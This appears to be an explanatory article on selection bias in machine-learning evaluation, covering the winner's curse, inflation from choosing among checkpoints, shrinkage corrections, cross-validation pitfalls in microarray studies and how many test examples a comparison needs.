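# Selection bias from small validation sets and reused test sets

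## What are validation and test sets for?

Selection bias in model evaluation is the error that arises when a developer uses the same examples to choose a machine-learning model and to measure how good it is. The chosen model tends to score higher on those examples than on new ones, and sometimes a different model would have been the better choice. To avoid this, developers use separate sets of examples for choosing a model and for measuring its performance.

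Suppose a developer is training a language model to answer medical questions. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to fit a large body of examples, the training set. The developer saves ten checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at ten points in training. The last copy is not always the best, since a model can begin to memorize its training examples. So the developer scores all ten on 100 questions that were not used in training. Checkpoint 7 gets the most right, with 78. The developer keeps it, deletes the rest and publishes an accuracy of 78%.

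The 100 questions served here as a validation set, which is a set of examples that a developer uses to choose among candidates but not to train them. A candidate can be anything chosen by its score, such as a prompt, a hyperparameter (a setting, such as the learning rate, that the developer fixes before training), or the threshold above which a safety filter blocks a message. But the same 100 questions also served as a test set, which is a set of examples used to measure the chosen candidate's performance. The textbook procedure uses different questions for the two sets.

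A set's use determines whether it is a validation set or a test set, whatever the file is called. Engineers also call a validation set a "dev set" and use "holdout" for either kind. Once the results on a test set guide a choice, it is also a validation set. The developer in the example doesn't have an untouched test set, meaning one whose results have influenced no earlier choice.

### True scores and sampling error

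The developer tests checkpoint 7 on these 100 questions to estimate its true score, the score to expect on new examples from the same source. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a publication by the US standards institute, calls performance on the questions in the set "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which questions went into the set.

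That luck is sampling error. Another 100 questions from the same source could have given checkpoint 7 a 72 or an 80. Part of the error comes from the choice of questions and part from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. The balance between the two can differ even when average scores are similar. In an example from NIST, models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when they met the same question again, but their performance varied more from one question to the next. Running each question several times reduces the error from inconsistent answers, but only adding questions reduces the error from the choice of questions.

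When a model that gets about half of all questions right is scored on 100 questions, the 95% range for its score is 9.8 percentage points either way, according to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training language models. Checkpoints from one training run are often closer together than that. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 fine-tuning runs and found a median gap of 3.5 points between a run's best and worst checkpoints. Scoring all the checkpoints on the same questions cancels some, but not all, of the error in comparing them.

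### Why the winner's score is biased

Suppose the developer had chosen checkpoint 7 before seeing any results. It would score too high on sets of 100 questions that happened to suit it and too low on others, but over many sets its scores would average out to its true score. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. A single unbiased estimate can still be well off, but it has no tendency to be off in a particular direction.

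Choosing a candidate by its score upsets that balance. Suppose two checkpoints each have a true score of 70%, and each is equally likely to score 65% or 75% on the set, independently of the other. In three of the four equally likely outcomes, at least one checkpoint scores 75%. If the developer always publishes the higher score, the published scores average (75 + 75 + 75 + 65) / 4 = 72.5%. Each checkpoint's own score is still unbiased, but publishing the higher one discards most of the low scores and keeps most of the high ones. The best-scoring candidate's measured score therefore tends to exceed its true score, which is called the winner's curse. The excess, here 2.5 points on average, is the inflation, and it depends on how many candidates there are and how noisy their scores are.

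Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed both points in one experiment. They generated artificial data from a known source so they could calculate true error rates. They trained a classifier on a fixed set of 256 examples under a fine grid of hyperparameter settings, and scored every setting on 100 validation sets of 64 examples each. Averaged over the 100 sets, the validation error at each setting closely matched the true error. But when they selected the best-scoring setting from each validation set, the validation errors of the selected settings were "strongly biased", and the resulting models ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With 256 validation examples instead of 64, the selected settings clustered more tightly around the true optimum.

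### Three harms

The most familiar result of selection bias is a reported score that is too high. The developer may also have kept the wrong checkpoint, giving users a worse model than one that was available. A safety guarantee based on the test may no longer hold. These harms often occur together, but any of them can occur alone.

Suppose checkpoint 7 has a true score of 74% and its nearest rival, checkpoint 9, has a true score of 70%. The table shows two sets of 100 questions that the developer might have used.

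| | Checkpoint 7 (true score 74%) | Checkpoint 9 (true score 70%) | Published score | Inflation | Lost through the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set A | 78 | 71 | 78% | 4 points | nothing |
| Question set B | 69 | 70 | 70% | none | 4 points |

With set A, the developer releases the right model but overstates its performance, while with set B they release the wrong model and report its score exactly. Set B is in one way the worse case, because a fresh test of the released model would confirm the 70%, and nobody would find out about the better checkpoint unless someone had kept it and scored it again.

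The two harms also have different causes, as Cawley and Talbot point out. If a scoring method added five points to every candidate's score, the reported score would be five points too high, but the same candidate would be chosen. The choice goes wrong because scores vary from one set of examples to the next. Cawley and Talbot conclude that, for choosing a candidate, low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias.

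*Reliable Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh, 2025) defines reliability as keeping an expected loss acceptably low, where the loss may be a count of safety-critical failures. For example, a developer might release a filter for harmful requests only if it misses at most 1 of 100 harmful test cases. A filter with a true miss rate of 5% would pass this test about 3.7% of the time, so the developer can guarantee that the test rejects a filter this bad about 96% of the time.

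Now suppose the developer builds ten filters, all with a true miss rate of 5%, and releases one that passes. If the filters' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 31%. Choosing among them doesn't make the released filter any worse, since all ten are equally bad. The developer publishes no score, only the earlier claim about the test, which is now false. In practice the filters would share many of their mistakes, which would lower the 31%, though normally not to the 3.7% chance for a single filter.

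*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) traces the failure to a loss of independence. A score on held-out examples supports a valid confidence interval because the examples had no influence on the model being scored. Testing many models and reporting only the best breaks that condition. If the full list of candidates was fixed before anyone saw the results, the developer can easily correct for the number of models tested and make a weaker claim. Correction is much harder when earlier results shape the later candidates, which is called adaptive reuse.

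In practice, a small validation set usually gives misleading results for some purposes and not others. Verma trained a small language model to answer questions by searching a text collection, and at first chose checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 41.7% on another set, NQ. On 500 questions each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Neighboring checkpoints also changed places in the ranking, so some of the close comparisons had been unreliable. But the most important choice held up, because the version of the training recipe that had looked best on the small sets was still the best on the large ones. These are one author's own runs, and two of his 500-question evaluations disagree about that version's overall average (30.8% against 23.1%), so selection may not explain the whole drop.

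### Faults that look similar

A model can perform worse than expected on new cases for reasons unrelated to how the developer chose it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists overfitting to benchmarks separately from the various reasons why results fail to transfer to the real world. One useful way to distinguish these faults is to check whether fresh examples from the same source would expose them. Fresh examples would expose selection bias, because if checkpoint 7 answers another 100 questions that nobody has used for choosing, its score will on average equal its true score.

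Contamination is the entry of test examples, or close copies of them, into the training data, so that the model can answer from memory. Fresh examples expose this too, if they are new to the model. If the source is a public website that the developer copied wholesale into the training set, another draw from it may be just as contaminated. A drop on fresh questions therefore doesn't show whether selection bias or contamination caused it. Scoring all ten checkpoints again on the fresh questions would help. Selection bias inflates the winner's score, so that score should drop while the average of all ten hardly changes. Contamination raises the score of every checkpoint that has trained on the leaked questions, so most of the scores should drop together. Keeping the test questions secret is one way to prevent contamination. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to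 Benchmark Performance*, a news item of July 2026, NIST has begun a program of independent evaluations on blind datasets.

Fresh examples from the same source don't help with distribution shift, which is a difference between the source of the test examples and the source of the cases met in use. The developer's 100 questions might come from licensing exams, while users describe their own symptoms in half-sentences and leave out important details. The true score, as defined above, would then be a score on exam questions. Even if the developer measured it perfectly, on ten thousand exam questions, they would still need examples from actual use to know how the model does with patients.

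The test may also measure the wrong thing. Exam questions might test recall of textbook facts when the developer wanted to know whether the model gives sound advice. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) discusses this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is intended to measure. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't fix the problem. Developers can check for it by comparing the scores with other evidence, such as whether they predict later performance, or whether they agree with other tests of the same ability and disagree with tests of different ones.

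### Why safety evaluation sets are often small

With a hundred thousand questions, the developer in the example could almost ignore sampling error, and most of the problem with selection would disappear too. But a larger validation set costs more because, as Chang and colleagues note, it requires more scoring and, where the selection rule needs them, more labels or reference answers. The extra cost is modest for exam questions with an answer key, but safety evaluations are often much more expensive per example.

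Some answers need an expert to judge them. For example, a microbiologist has to judge whether a reply would help someone culture a dangerous pathogen. Each candidate model produces its own replies, so the work grows with the number of candidates. If ten checkpoints each answer 100 questions, the expert has 1,000 replies to judge, which takes 250 hours at 15 minutes per reply.

Other tests take a long time to run. If developers are worried about what an AI agent does over a working day with access to a company's files, one example may be an eight-hour task. Running 100 such tasks on each of ten checkpoints takes 8,000 hours of computing. Developers can run the tasks in parallel to finish sooner, but they still have to pay for all the computing.

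Harmful cases may also be rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the kind of request that a filter should catch, a random sample needs about a million conversations to include 100 of them. Developers can get examples with far less effort by writing harmful requests themselves or searching for them with an existing classifier. This reduces sampling error but introduces distribution shift, because the examples no longer come from the same distribution as the requests the filter will face.

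The most expensive examples are probably whole models. To test whether a method can detect a hidden objective, researchers may deliberately train models that have one. Each model is then one example, so ten models with a thousand transcripts each still provide only ten examples for estimating how well the method would work on a new model. Chang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their 75 runs came from only 24 configurations of model, data and training method, so they calculated uncertainty from the configurations, keeping runs that shared one together.

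A small set is also hard to divide. A team with 60 expert-labeled cases can use 30 to choose a model and 30 to measure its performance, but the scores on both halves will be noisy. Or it can use all 60 for both, which makes the choice better informed but leaves no unbiased score to report.

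## How much does picking the best candidate inflate its score?

Suppose all ten checkpoints of the medical model are equally good, with a true score of 70%. Whichever one the developer picks has a true score of 70%, so if the winner scores above that on average, the excess is inflation.

### Equally good candidates

On n questions, a checkpoint with true score p has a sampling error with standard deviation e = √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7, e is 4.6 percentage points on 100 questions and 1.4 points on 1,000. The errors roughly follow a normal distribution, so each checkpoint's measured score is 70% + e × Z, where Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume for now that the ten draws are independent. The checkpoint with the largest Z wins, so for K candidates:

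expected inflation = e × m(K)

Here m(K) is the average value of the largest of K such draws. The largest draw has probability density K × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(K − 1) at each value z, where φ(z) is the density of a single draw at z and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw falls below z. Any of the K draws can be the one that lands at z, and the other K − 1 must then all fall below it. Averaging z over this density gives m(K) = 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.54 for 10 and 1.77 for 16. Textbooks often use the shortcut √(2 ln K), but it works only for large K. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), a study of language models that rewrite their own prompts, points out that the shortcut gives 1.67 for 4 candidates.

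With ten checkpoints and 100 questions, the expected inflation is 1.54 × 4.6, or about 7 points. On average, the developer would publish a score of 77% for a model that gets 70% of questions right.

| Number of checkpoints | Expected winning score on 100 questions | Expected winning score on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 72.2% |
| 16 | 78.1% | 72.6% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 73.6% |

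Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 checkpoints to 100 raises it by about 63%, while going from 100 questions to 1,000 cuts it by 68%. But some inflation is almost certain even with ten candidates. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) gives an argument for this that doesn't depend on normal errors. If each score is equally likely to land above or below the truth, all ten land below it with probability (1/2)^10, or about one time in a thousand, and in every other case the winner's score is too high.

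### Candidates that really differ

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) introduced the term in *The Optimizer's Curse* for the disappointment that tends to follow when a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value. In their simplest example, three options have equal true values and independent errors, and the expected disappointment is 0.85e, which is the formula above with K = 3.

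They then moved the true values apart in equal steps. An error in their simulation made the published figures too small, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*. Some of the corrected figures are below, in units of e.

| Gap between neighboring true values | Expected inflation | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85e | 33% |
| 0.4e | 0.78e | 50% |
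| 1.0e | 0.54e | 73% |
| 2.0e | 0.21e | 92% |
| 3.0e | 0.07e | 98% |

As the gaps widen, the best option wins more often without luck, so inflation falls, but slowly. For a gap of 1.0e, the original paper gave a disappointment of 0.22e, less than half the correct figure. On 100 questions, a gap of 1.0e is about 4.6 points. Chang and colleagues found a median gap of only 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a whole run, so many choices among checkpoints on sets of that size probably belong near the top of the table, where inflation is close to its maximum and the best checkpoint often loses.

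A developer never knows the true gaps, but may have a rough idea of how much checkpoints vary. Suppose their true scores follow a normal distribution around the group's average, with standard deviation s. The measured scores then have variance s² + e², of which only s² comes from real differences. If the developer drew a line to predict true scores from measured scores, its slope would be

s² / (s² + e²)

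The shrinkage factor is the share of a checkpoint's measured lead over the average that the developer should expect to be real. Animal breeders have long used the same calculation, which Hu and Tang identify as the breeder's equation. The offspring of selected parents inherit only part of their parents' advantage because some of it came from good feeding and luck.

Suppose the ten checkpoints average 70% and s is 3 points. On 100 questions, the factor is 9 / (9 + 21), or 0.30. The winner's measured score averages 78.4%, but only 30% of its 8.4-point lead over the average is real, so its expected true score is 72.5%. On 1,000 questions, the factor is 0.81, and the winner has a lower measured score, 75.1% on average, but a higher expected true score, 74.2%.

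If s and e are right, the shrunken score is the best guess of a checkpoint's true score whatever its measured score, so the correction also works for the winner. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian form of this adjustment, which estimates the spread of true values along with the values themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports that its author published a similar analysis a year after theirs.

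With few candidates, s is hard to estimate. The developer can subtract e² from the variance of the measured scores, but the variance of ten scores is typically off by almost half. In the example, its expected value is 30, with a standard deviation of 14. After subtracting e² = 21, the developer could easily get an estimate of s² that is below zero or more than twice the correct value of 9.

If every checkpoint has answered the same number of questions, shrinkage lowers the winner's score without changing the ranking. It can change the ranking if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one checkpoint gets 80% on 50 questions and another gets 77% on 500. With the same average and spread as before, the first score shrinks to 71.8% and the second to 74.8%, so the developer should choose the second checkpoint.

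Correcting the winner's score doesn't always make it more accurate. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulations of randomized experiments, including some based on data from a platform where companies test versions of a web page on their visitors. The winner's raw score was the most accurate estimate when the versions differed a lot, but cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another, did best when they were similar.

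### Errors that candidates share

The ten checkpoints all answer the same questions, so their errors aren't independent. If the set contains many easy questions, all ten score too high. Each checkpoint's error has a shared part, equal for all ten, and an individual part. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order, so the shared part doesn't affect which checkpoint is picked. It also averages zero across fresh sets of questions. Hu and Tang show that under these conditions only the individual part contributes to the expected inflation.

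The developer can estimate the individual part by counting the questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong, since only those questions separate their scores. For equally good checkpoints, the variance of the individual part is d / 2n, where d is the share of questions on which a pair disagrees in this way. If the checkpoints' errors were independent, two with a true score of 70% would disagree on 42% of questions, and the standard deviation would be 4.6 points, as before. If they disagree on only 10%, the standard deviation is 2.2 points. The expected inflation among ten checkpoints then falls from 7 points to 3.4, and the winner scores about 73.4%.

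The ranking also becomes more reliable. In the example where s is 3 points, the shrinkage factor rises from 0.30 to 0.64 when we calculate it with the individual error instead of the total error. But the published score still includes the shared error. That error has a standard deviation of 4 points here, so the developer could easily publish 69% or 78% for the same model, depending on which questions went into the set.

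In Hu and Tang's experiments, a language model wrote four new versions of a prompt at a time, and each was scored against the current version on the same examples. Errors specific to each candidate, rather than shared among them, made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in the measured gains. If the candidates were equally good, the inflation would be about a quarter to a third smaller than with independent errors of the same total variance, so assuming independence overstates the problem here, but not by very much.

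### Keeping only measured improvements

Developers often adopt a change only if it scores higher than the current version. This is selection even with only one change, because they throw away every result in which the change scores lower.

Suppose a change lowers the true score by e, where e is now the standard deviation of the error in the measured difference between the two versions. If the developer recorded every test of the change, the measured differences would average −e, which is correct. But the change looks like an improvement only when the error is above +e, which happens about 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that the error in those cases averages 1.53e, so the developer sees an average gain of 0.53e from a change that lowers the true score by e.

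A change with no effect passes half the time, and when it passes, its measured gain is 0.80e too high on average. A change that helps by e passes 84% of the time, and its measured gain is then 0.29e too high on average. The bias in accepted gains therefore depends on the mix of changes the developer tests. If half the changes help by e and half harm by e, the average overstatement is 0.48e, and 16% of the accepted changes are harmful. If nine in ten are harmful, the average overstatement rises to 1.07e, and 63% of the accepted changes are harmful.

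When proposed changes lower the true score on average, zero is too low a threshold for accepting a measured gain. Hu and Tang give the rule that maximizes the expected true improvement of a single step when errors are independent. It accepts the best-measured change only if its gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect of the proposed changes, s is the spread of those effects, and e is the error in a measured difference. If μ is −2 points, s is 2 points and e is 3.2 points, the threshold is about 5 points. Few developers would know μ and s well enough to use this threshold with confidence, and a rule that is best for one step may not be best over a long search.

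### The gene studies

Cancer researchers faced an extreme case of the winner's curse in the early 2000s. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, and researchers hoped to diagnose tumors from a handful of those genes. Every possible set of genes was a candidate, and researchers had fewer than a hundred samples to choose among them.

With so few samples, they relied on cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into parts, called folds, trains on all but one fold, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. The average error estimates how well the modeling method works on new data. Researchers can also use cross-validation to choose a model. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, a methods paper, credits the statistician Stone with first clearly separating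 these two uses.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, pointed out that several published studies had selected genes using all the samples and then cross-validated only the rule built from those genes. Each left-out sample had already been used to choose the genes, so it was no longer a fair test.

Ambroise and McLachlan examined 62 colon samples (40 tumors and 22 normal tissues) with 2,000 genes each, and 72 leukemia samples of two types with 7,129 genes each. They cut each set to 400 genes and built a simple linear rule by adding one gene at a time, using the cross-validated error to choose each gene. Such a search scores about 1,200 candidates to reach three genes. With three genes, the cross-validated error was 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukemia data. When they repeated the gene selection from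 the beginning in each of ten folds, the estimated error rose to about 15% for colon rules with more than seven genes, and to about 5% for leukemia.

Creating a new test set after choosing the genes didn't remove the bias. An earlier team chose three colon genes using all the samples, then randomly split them into training and test sets 200 times and reported an average error of 10.7%. The size of the bias also depended on a few difficult samples. In a further analysis with a different classifier, Ambroise and McLachlan removed six colon samples with doubtful labels, and the estimated bias almost disappeared.

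In *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008) later compared the two procedures on 78 breast cancer patients. They tried to predict which patients' cancer would spread within five years, starting from 5,422 genes and repeatedly discarding the least useful.

| Genes in the rule | Error if genes are chosen once, on all patients | Error if genes are chosen afresh in each fold |
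|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 29% |
| 64 | 10% | 33% |
| 256 | 17% | 29% |
| 5,422 (all) | 37% | 37% |

The two estimates agree in the last row, where there is no choice of genes. Among these rows, the gap is largest at 64 genes, where the first procedure's error estimate is less than a third of the second's. McLachlan and colleagues point out that a researcher who picks the rule with 8 genes because its 29% is the lowest figure in the second column has made another choice on the same data, so 29% is again too optimistic.

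Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets with no signal. Each had two classes of 20 samples, with random numbers for all 6,000 gene measurements, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new samples. For two common types of classifier, they chose the settings with the lowest cross-validated error and tested the result on 20,000 fresh samples. The true error was 50%, but the average cross-validated error of the winning settings was 37.8% for one type and 41.7% for the other. For both types, the estimate was more than 20 points too low in over a fifth of the datasets. Repeating the tuning inside each fold, a procedure called nested cross-validation, removed most of the bias.

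These figures are close to what the formula for equally good candidates gives for a small K. With 40 independent results and a true error of 50%, e would be 7.9 points, so the formula would give an inflation of 12.2 points for about ten independent candidates and 8.3 points for about four. For the second classifier, Varma and Simon searched far more than four candidates in a wide grid over two settings, but neighboring settings classify most samples the same way, so they share most of their errors. The comparison is rough because cross-validated results on the same 40 samples aren't independent.

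### Variance, bias and unfair comparisons

The expected squared error of a score is its squared bias plus its variance. Both parts matter in a published score, but Cawley and Talbot argued that a noisy score can be worse than a biased one for choosing a model.

Checkpoints 7 and 9 from the earlier example have true scores of 74% and 70%. An unbiased test with an independent error of 4.5 points on each score ranks them correctly about 74% of the time. A test that scores every checkpoint 10 points too low, but has an independent error of only 2 points, ranks them correctly about 92% of the time. The second test is unsuitable for publishing a score but clearly better for choosing a checkpoint. This only holds if the bias is similar for all candidates. If an automatic grader gives long answers higher scores, grading more answers reduces the variance but does not remove the advantage of the checkpoint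 that writes the longest ones.

Cawley and Talbot criticized the common preference for leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single example. Researchers liked it because it is almost unbiased, but its variance can be high, and its lack of bias is of little help in choosing settings.

Cawley and Talbot also found that selection bias can make one method look better than another when it isn't. They compared three closely related classifiers on 13 standard datasets, most of them divided into training and test sets in 100 different ways. When they tuned every classifier afresh on each training set, the average ranks were 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08, and the differences were not statistically significant. Many published studies had used a faster procedure, tuning on only the first five training sets and using the median of each setting for all 100. When Cawley and Talbot applied this procedure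 to just one of the classifiers, kernel ridge regression, its average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others. The difference became statistically significant, though they call the advantage "entirely spurious".

Part of the problem is that examples used for tuning reappear in later test sets. But the bias remained when Cawley and Talbot generated artificial data with no overlap between any of the sets. Taking the median of five tuning runs averages out some of the errors in those runs, so the models evaluated with the shortcut are better tuned than those a user with one training set would get.

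Using the shortcut for every classifier doesn't make the comparison fair either. On five of the 13 datasets, it favored kernel ridge regression significantly more than another of the three classifiers. In a further test, Cawley and Talbot deliberately made the tuning of kernel ridge regression noisier. This version had the least reliable tuning and gained the most from the shortcut, which hid the poor performance that fresh tuning revealed.

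The inflation was much smaller in Cawley and Talbot's experiments than in the gene studies. When they tuned once on all the data and then cross-validated with the settings fixed, the estimated error was too low on all 13 datasets, but by at most 1.2 points. They were tuning only two settings, usually with several hundred examples. Still, this bias was often as large as the differences between competing classifiers.

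### When a longer search makes the choice worse

A longer search normally inflates the published score more, but it can also find a better model. Suppose the developer scores 100 checkpoints instead of ten, still on 100 questions, with independent errors and true scores that again average 70% with a spread of 3 points. The winner's expected measured score rises from 78.4% to 83.7%, while its expected true score rises from 72.5% to 74.1%. The expected inflation therefore grows from 5.9 to 9.6 points. The model still improves on average because each new checkpoint is another chance to find a good one, and better checkpoints tend to score higher.

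This depends on the new candidates being as good on average as the old ones, with scores that are no noisier. In many searches the new candidates are worse. A developer usually starts from sensible settings and finds the easy improvements first. Later steps move further from those settings, in directions that may help only on the validation examples.

Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples and let an optimizer adjust a classifier's hyperparameters to reduce the cross-validated error on each. The cross-validated error fell steadily over 100 steps, but the true error fell only for about the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. Stopping early would have given a better model on average.

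Adding hyperparameters can have the same effect. On the 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that uses one scale setting for all input features with a version that has a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can match the simple one by giving every feature the same setting, so a perfect search could never do worse with it. In practice, its test error was significantly lower on only one dataset and significantly higher on most of them. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples, the flexible version had a better selection score, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. The one dataset where it was significantly better had 1,300 training examples, the most of any in the collection, so the search may have had less noise to fit.

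The true score can also fall gradually as a developer keeps adopting changes. Hu and Tang consider a case in which every proposed change is slightly harmful and the developer tests each one on fresh examples. The developer adopts any change that looks good by luck, so the true score falls even though every adopted change shows a gain. Suppose each change lowers the true score by 1 point and the error in a measured difference is 3.2 points. If the developer tests one change per round, it passes about 38% of the time and shows an average gain of 2.2 points when it does. After 20 rounds, the developer has adopted seven or eight changes with measured gains totaling about 16 points, but the model is about 7.5 points worse. Testing more changes per round speeds up the decline, while testing on more examples slows it down.

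If the developer uses the same examples in every round, the drift may be weaker. The current version won partly by luck on those examples, so a new change has to beat an inflated score. This possible effect, which Hu and Tang call lock-in, could make the developer reject harmful changes, but also useful ones. In Hu and Tang's tests of GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, a longer search on the same 16 validation examples made little difference to the true result. On a question-classification task, the true gain was 19.2 points after 1,000 scoring calls and 18.5 after 2,250.

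## How many examples does a choice between models need?

A developer planning a validation set has to decide what size of difference matters, then work out how many questions are needed to detect it. That number depends on whether they want to measure one model, compare two, or choose from a long list.

### Measuring one model and comparing two

A score's standard error is the standard deviation of its sampling error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p on n questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so a checkpoint that gets 70% on 100 questions has an interval from 61% to 79%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions, and narrowing it to 2 points on either side takes about 2,000 questions.

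When two checkpoints answer the same n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores (the paired difference) is about √(q/n), where q is the share of questions that only one of them answers correctly. For q = 10% and n = 100, the standard error is 3.2 points. It would be 6.5 points if each checkpoint answered a separate set of 100 questions.

Suppose the developer wants to detect a true gap of 2 points. They will call a difference real only if equally good checkpoints would show one that large less than 5% of the time (the 5% level), and they want an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power). For a gap g, the number of questions is

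n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − g²) / g²

With 10% disagreement, this gives about 1,950 questions. The checkpoints then disagree on about 195, and the better one gets about 117 of those right while the other gets 78, a lead of 39. If the checkpoints were equally good, the lead would have a standard deviation of √195, or 14, so the developer needs to see a lead of about 28. Because of sampling error, the observed lead falls below 28 about one time in five. If each checkpoint were tested on separate questions, the developer would need about 8,240 for each.

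A developer who has to release one of the two checkpoints needs fewer questions. Choosing the higher scorer on 100 questions gives the better checkpoint about 74% of the time, and about 680 questions would raise this to 95%. The stricter test makes sense when a mistaken switch is costly, for example when the current model has passed expensive safety tests and the new one hasn't. If the checkpoints disagree on 10 of 100 questions, an exact version of that test requires one checkpoint to be right on at least 9 of those 10.

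Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out these methods for language models when developers usually bolded the highest score and left out error bars. In his worked example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and he concluded that new test sets should have at least 1,000. But the example assumes that a model's answers have no randomness. With the randomness he assumes in another example, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions.

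### A list of candidates fixed in advance

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often a score can be badly wrong. On n independent questions, the chance that a candidate's measured score differs from its true score by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²), whatever the true score. For K candidates, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most K times as large. If the developer tolerates a failure probability δ, solving for n gives

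n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

The middle column of the table shows the result for an error of at most 5 points (ε = 0.05) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The last column uses a normal approximation instead of Hoeffding's inequality and assumes the candidates have a true score of 70%.

| Number of candidates | Questions according to the bound | Questions according to the normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
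| 1 | 740 | 320 |
| 100 | 1,660 | 1,020 |
| 10,000 | 2,580 | 1,750 |

Going from 1 candidate to 100 takes about 920 more questions, and so does going from 100 to 10,000. The number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, because the bound on each candidate's chance of a large error falls exponentially as questions are added. Another 920 questions divide that bound by 100, which makes up for having 100 times as many candidates. Improving precision takes many more questions than adding candidates does. For 100 candidates, reducing the permitted error from 5 points to 1 point raises the requirement from 1,660 questions to about 41,500.

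If every score is within 5 points of its true value, the winner's score is inflated by at most 5 points. The winner's true score is at most 10 points below the best candidate's, because the winner may have scored 5 points too high and the best candidate 5 points too low. *Automatic Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, 1988) derives bounds on this shortfall for whole families of classifiers, such as linear and nearest-neighbor rules, without assuming anything about the distribution of the data.

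The bound is conservative for several reasons. Hoeffding's inequality allows for a true score of 50%, where results vary most, and is loose even there. Adding up the candidates' chances of a large error overstates the combined chance when errors coincide, and checkpoints from one run share much of their error. The bound also describes an unlucky case rather than the average. Among 100 equally good and independent checkpoints, the expected inflation on 1,660 questions is 2.8 points.

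The bound applies only if the developer fixes the list of candidates before seeing any results on the set. Adaptive reuse needs different bounds.

### Examples that count for less than one

These formulas assume independent questions, but many test sets contain groups of related ones. For example, a reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test of this kind. Treating the questions as independent gave 0.44 points, while accounting for the groups gave 1.34.

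Survey statisticians express this loss as the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between results on two questions from the same group. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective size of the set. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this approach on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each grade-school math problem from a template. A small math model answered 100 problems at a time. The standard deviation of its score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the target score only 51% of the time.

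The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula 100 problems from 10 templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Adding variants of the same templates hardly helps. Qiu calculates that going from 5 to 10 variants per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. The correlation was much lower, about 0.04, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks from 12 code repositories. There, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Qiu estimated the correlation from the published results of other systems, and results from as few as three systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. A developer who has already scored a few checkpoints could estimate the correlation from those results.

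Qiu's figures describe the error in a single score. When two checkpoints answer the same problems, they share some of the error from the random choice of templates, so the difference between their scores may be less noisy. Miller gives a formula for the standard error of a paired difference when problems come in groups.

Rare errors also make a set less informative than its size suggests. Guyon et al. (1998), in *What Size Test Set Gives Good Error Rate Estimates*, calculated that a handwriting recognizer with an error rate of about 1% must be tested on at least 10,000 independent characters for the developer to be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 1.25 times the measured one. A set of that size contains only about 100 errors, and the number of errors limits the relative precision. Guyon et al. suggest taking 100 characters from each of 100 writers. But if results on two characters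 by the same writer had a correlation of even 0.01, the design effect would be about 2 and the effective size about 5,000.

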